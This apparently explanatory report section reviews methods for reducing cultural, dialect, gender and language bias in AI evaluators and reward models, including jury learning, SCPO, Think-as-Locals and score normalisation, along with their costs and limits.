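For citations, the usual correction is to compare each paper only with others from its field and year. Scientific Judge's training data did this by pairing papers, and *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* does it with a formula for a paper with c citations:

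normalised score = log(1 + c)/(average of log(1 + c) for the same field and year)

Suppose this average is 2.5 in medicine and 1.0 in history. A medical paper with 20 citations then scores 1.22, and a history paper with four scores 1.61. The logarithm keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the average.

Like the similar correction for ChatGPT's scores, this correction removes real differences between fields along with any bias. It does not remove the citation gaps between countries within a field.

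### Keeping raters' disagreements

When several people label the same text, developers usually train on the majority's answer, which discards the views of a consistent minority. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran instead trained one model to predict each rater's label separately. On seven subjective tasks, this model matched or outperformed the standard approach, and it better predicted which texts people would disagree about.

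Someone must still decide how to combine the predictions. Suppose AAL speakers make up 10% of raters and call a certain kind of harmless post offensive 20% of the time, while other raters call it offensive 70% of the time. Overall, 65% of ratings would be "offensive". A classifier that predicts this figure accurately and removes posts above 50% would remove such posts, as would a classifier trained on majority votes.

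*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose views count by setting the make-up of a jury, such as six AAL speakers and six others. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each one's verdict, and averages the verdicts. Its final answer is the median of these averages. In the example above, a jury split evenly between the two groups would call the post offensive 45% of the time, and the post would stay up.

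Later studies disagree about whether a rater's demographic group helps to predict their labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that an earlier team found real groups predicted labels no better than randomly shuffled ones, but it reached a different conclusion with the same data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) mentions a Llama-based model that gained nothing from demographic information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, still lists the usefulness of modelling individuals or groups as a question for further work.

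Grouping raters by how they label avoids the problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clustered raters who tended to agree and modelled each cluster. This outperformed both majority voting and a separate model for every rater, and it needed less computing than the separate models. But the clusters don't obviously correspond to communities, so a developer who wants to protect AAL speakers would still need to know which clusters represent their views.

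Ali and colleagues found that training chatbots on every individual rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings for the 1,761 answers also provided about three times as many training examples, which could explain part of the difference. A model could also score as less toxic without treating a minority more fairly, for example by avoiding a dialect that raters associate with hostility.

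### Balancing a country's preferences against a global model

Reward models trained on preferences from many countries can still favour the countries that supplied most of the data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCPO, a method for adapting a reward model to one country without moving it too far from widely shared preferences.

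SCPO starts with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. The researchers took choices that people in one country had made between pairs of answers in PRISM, and used the global model to score both answers in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into the probability that the global model gives to the person's choice. The standard version of SCPO discards the pair if this probability is 50% or more, because the global model already scores the chosen answer at least as high as the other.

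The remaining pairs then receive a weight, which determines how strongly each one affects training:

weight = the smaller of 1 and exp((r(chosen) - r(rejected))/β)

Here, r is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With β = 1:

| Global model's lead for the rejected answer | Chance that it agrees with the person | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 43% | 0.76 |
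| 1.40 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 6.25 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

These leads come from real pairs, the smallest from a South African's choice between two poems about family and the largest from a Canadian's choice between two answers about learning Japanese late in life. Finally, the researchers trained a copy of the global model on the weighted pairs, so that the South African's choice counted about 390 times as much as the Canadian's.

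They tested the method on people who had not supplied training data, in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The table gives the average share of choices that two reward models predicted correctly, and the same figure for only those choices on which the OpenAssistant global model had been wrong:

| Training | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model | OpenAssistant, choices the global model got wrong |
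|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% | 0% |
| All of the country's choices | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% | 40.6% |

A model trained only on disagreements learned to contradict the global model, and did worse overall than guessing. Adding the weights prevented this. The full method raised the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy by just 0.6 points compared with ordinary training on all of a country's choices, or by 1.3 points after the researchers tuned its settings. It lowered the accuracy of the newer and larger Tülu 3 model by 1.5 points.

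The largest gain was in Mexico, where the OpenAssistant model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%. The published percentages imply that the Mexican test contained about 122 pairs, so the gain is roughly eight more correct pairs, from a handful of people. The study's margins of error include variation between training runs, but not variation from testing a different group of Mexicans.

Oh and colleagues also compared the scores with answers to international opinion surveys. In four countries, average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, although it fell slightly in Australia. They chose these countries because SCPO had already done well there, so the benefit is probably smaller elsewhere.

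The weighting assumes that a person who strongly contradicts the global model has probably made a mistake or has an extreme view. Some cases fit, such as one where the preferred answer about slicing a cheesecake ended in stray computer code. But the rule could also protect a bias in the global model. If that model wrongly scored an answer in standard English two points above an equally good answer in AAL, a rater's choice of the AAL answer would get a weight of only 0.14. A stronger bias would further reduce the weight of choices that could correct it.

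### Making a model state its criteria

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who created the CARB test of cultural knowledge, tried to stop reward models from relying on superficial features. Their method, Think-as-Locals, trains a model to write criteria suited to the culture before choosing between answers. The model receives a reward for choosing correctly, and a further reward if its criteria make the correct choice more probable.

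Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of the gain may have come from the training data, because an existing method retrained on comparable data reached 75.5%. In a separate check, the trained model's judgements depended more on cultural facts, and less on wording or language, than the original model's. Some of the training data was the researchers' own material, so an independent test would better show how far the improvement extends.

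### Hiding names and affiliations

Removing an author's name and university from a manuscript prevents an evaluator from reacting to them directly. In the *PNAS* experiment, this would have removed the penalty of about 1% for little-known universities.

Clues remain in the text, as signs of gender did in the admissions experiment, and dialect is even harder to hide. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and found that dialect had a much more consistent effect than names. All 19 models rated texts in AAL as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Rewriting every text in standard English would hide the dialect, but it could also change the meaning, and it would treat the dialect itself as the problem.

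Blinding a model trained on human reviews must first involve hiding authors' names from the reviewers whose judgments it learns from. If those reviewers saw the names and favored prestigious authors, the model can learn the same preference from clues in the text, even when the names are removed from its input.

### Instructions to be fair

Instructions are easier to change than labels or training. *Who Gets Cited?* tested them as a way to reduce gender bias in how language models choose references. Each model received the title and abstract of one of 660 articles and a list of papers the article had cited, and picked the ten most relevant. The study replaced the real authors with invented ones whose names were clearly male or female, so that each paper had male names in some lists and female names in others.

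GPT-4o chose men's papers about 9% more often than women's when each was tested as the minority in a list. Two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was more common. The researchers then told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to put relevance first, not to prefer men or the majority gender, and not to guess gender from names.

The instruction reduced the bias only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically robust. When women were in the majority, the instruction strengthened the preference for the majority. The study tested only one wording on two models, so better instructions or newer models might do more. It did not test bias by country or language. Leaving out the names would have removed the gender cue, but according to the study, author information is often useful for selecting references.

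### Asking a different question

Some apparent bias arises because an evaluator answers a question that doesn't match the user's purpose. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* had GPT-4o-mini score 1,566 articles with at least one author based in Mauritius. One set of instructions used the quality criteria of the UK's REF. Another asked how valuable the research was to Mauritius, and listed priorities such as sugar cane, tourism and renewable energy. Both used a scale from one to four:

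| Broad field | Articles | Average for quality | Average for value to Mauritius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 791 | 2.97 | 2.26 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 447 | 2.68 | 1.86 |
| Social sciences | 307 | 2.64 | 2.59 |
| Arts and humanities | 21 | 2.82 | 1.82 |

The social sciences came last for quality and first for value to Mauritius. Within each broad field, the two scores had almost no positive relationship. A smaller revision that kept the REF criteria but defined significance as significance for Mauritius barely changed the ranking of articles.

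The new question measures something a national funder may care about more than quality, but it doesn't remove a bias from the quality scores. No experts scored the articles, so it is unknown how well the question measures this. The model may have been responding partly to the country's name. In each of the three larger fields, at least 47 of the 50 articles that gained most from the new question mentioned Mauritius in the title or abstract, compared with at most one of the 50 that gained least. Authors could exploit this by adding a sentence about Mauritius to an abstract.

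The question also lowers the scores of research whose benefits are indirect. Research that classifies plants and fungi scored relatively low for value to Mauritius, but according to the study, it helps to build expertise the country may need later. The study suggests using both kinds of score together.

### Adjusting scores by language

Developers can also leave the evaluator alone and correct its scores. If a reward model scores one language higher overall, they can subtract that language's average:

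adjusted score = (score - average for the language)/standard deviation for the language

In the earlier example, the same two answers scored 2 and -1 in English and 4 and 1 in Hindi. Subtracting each language's average score, 0.5 for English and 2.5 for Hindi, gives 1.5 and -1.5 in both languages, and dividing by the standard deviation changes both pairs equally. A threshold of zero then keeps the better answer and rejects the worse one in either language. Setting a separate threshold for each language at its average score has the same effect.

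The averages must come from answers of equal quality, such as professional translations of the same answers. If developers used ordinary chatbot answers instead, and the Hindi ones really were worse, the adjustment would hide the difference. Any such system also depends on identifying the language correctly.

No adjustment of this kind can change which of two answers in the same language scores higher. The reward model that ranked chat answers well in English but poorly in Hebrew would still rank Hebrew answers poorly. A single average per language may also not be enough, because an answer's score can depend on the language of the question too. With 23 languages, developers would have to calibrate 529 combinations of question and answer language.

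For essays, the equivalent would be to subtract points according to the writer's first language. This could equalise group averages, but a German speaker whose essay had received the right mark would lose points because the scorer overrates other German speakers. It would also remove from the scores any real difference in English ability between the groups.

### Costs and who sets the standard

A successful correction can look like a failure if developers test it on the old labels, as in the worked example of biased ratings. Developers need some labels from a fairer process, such as blind re-marking by raters from several backgrounds, to tell whether lower agreement with the old labels is a loss of accuracy or the removal of a shared prejudice.

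Collecting enough labels is hardest for the groups that most need them. SCPO included countries with little more than 20 participants in PRISM. If 20 randomly chosen people split evenly between two answers, the margin of error is about ±22 percentage points, and with 100 people it is about ±10. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 raters produced noisy rankings of models. Combining countries into regions would give larger samples but could hide differences between the countries.

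Treating a country as a single culture is also risky. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in values within each. A model trained on "Mexican" preferences could be wrong about what many Mexicans prefer, especially those in minorities. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that their English-language data may not represent what people prefer in Spanish or Hebrew. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which they preferred. Evaluators could therefore choose an answer that matches a national stereotype even if few people in the country prefer it.

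Each method also gives someone the power to define the correct score. In jury learning, the developer allocates the seats, and in the Mauritius study, the researchers wrote the list of national priorities. SCPO's designers treated the preferences of the United States and the United Kingdom as the majority view and left both countries out of the training.

More data will not settle every such choice. In PRISM's US sample, no model was a person's favourite more than 45% of the time. A chatbot developer could let users choose between models, but an examination board or journal has to give each essay or paper one result, so it must decide whose judgement that result should represent.
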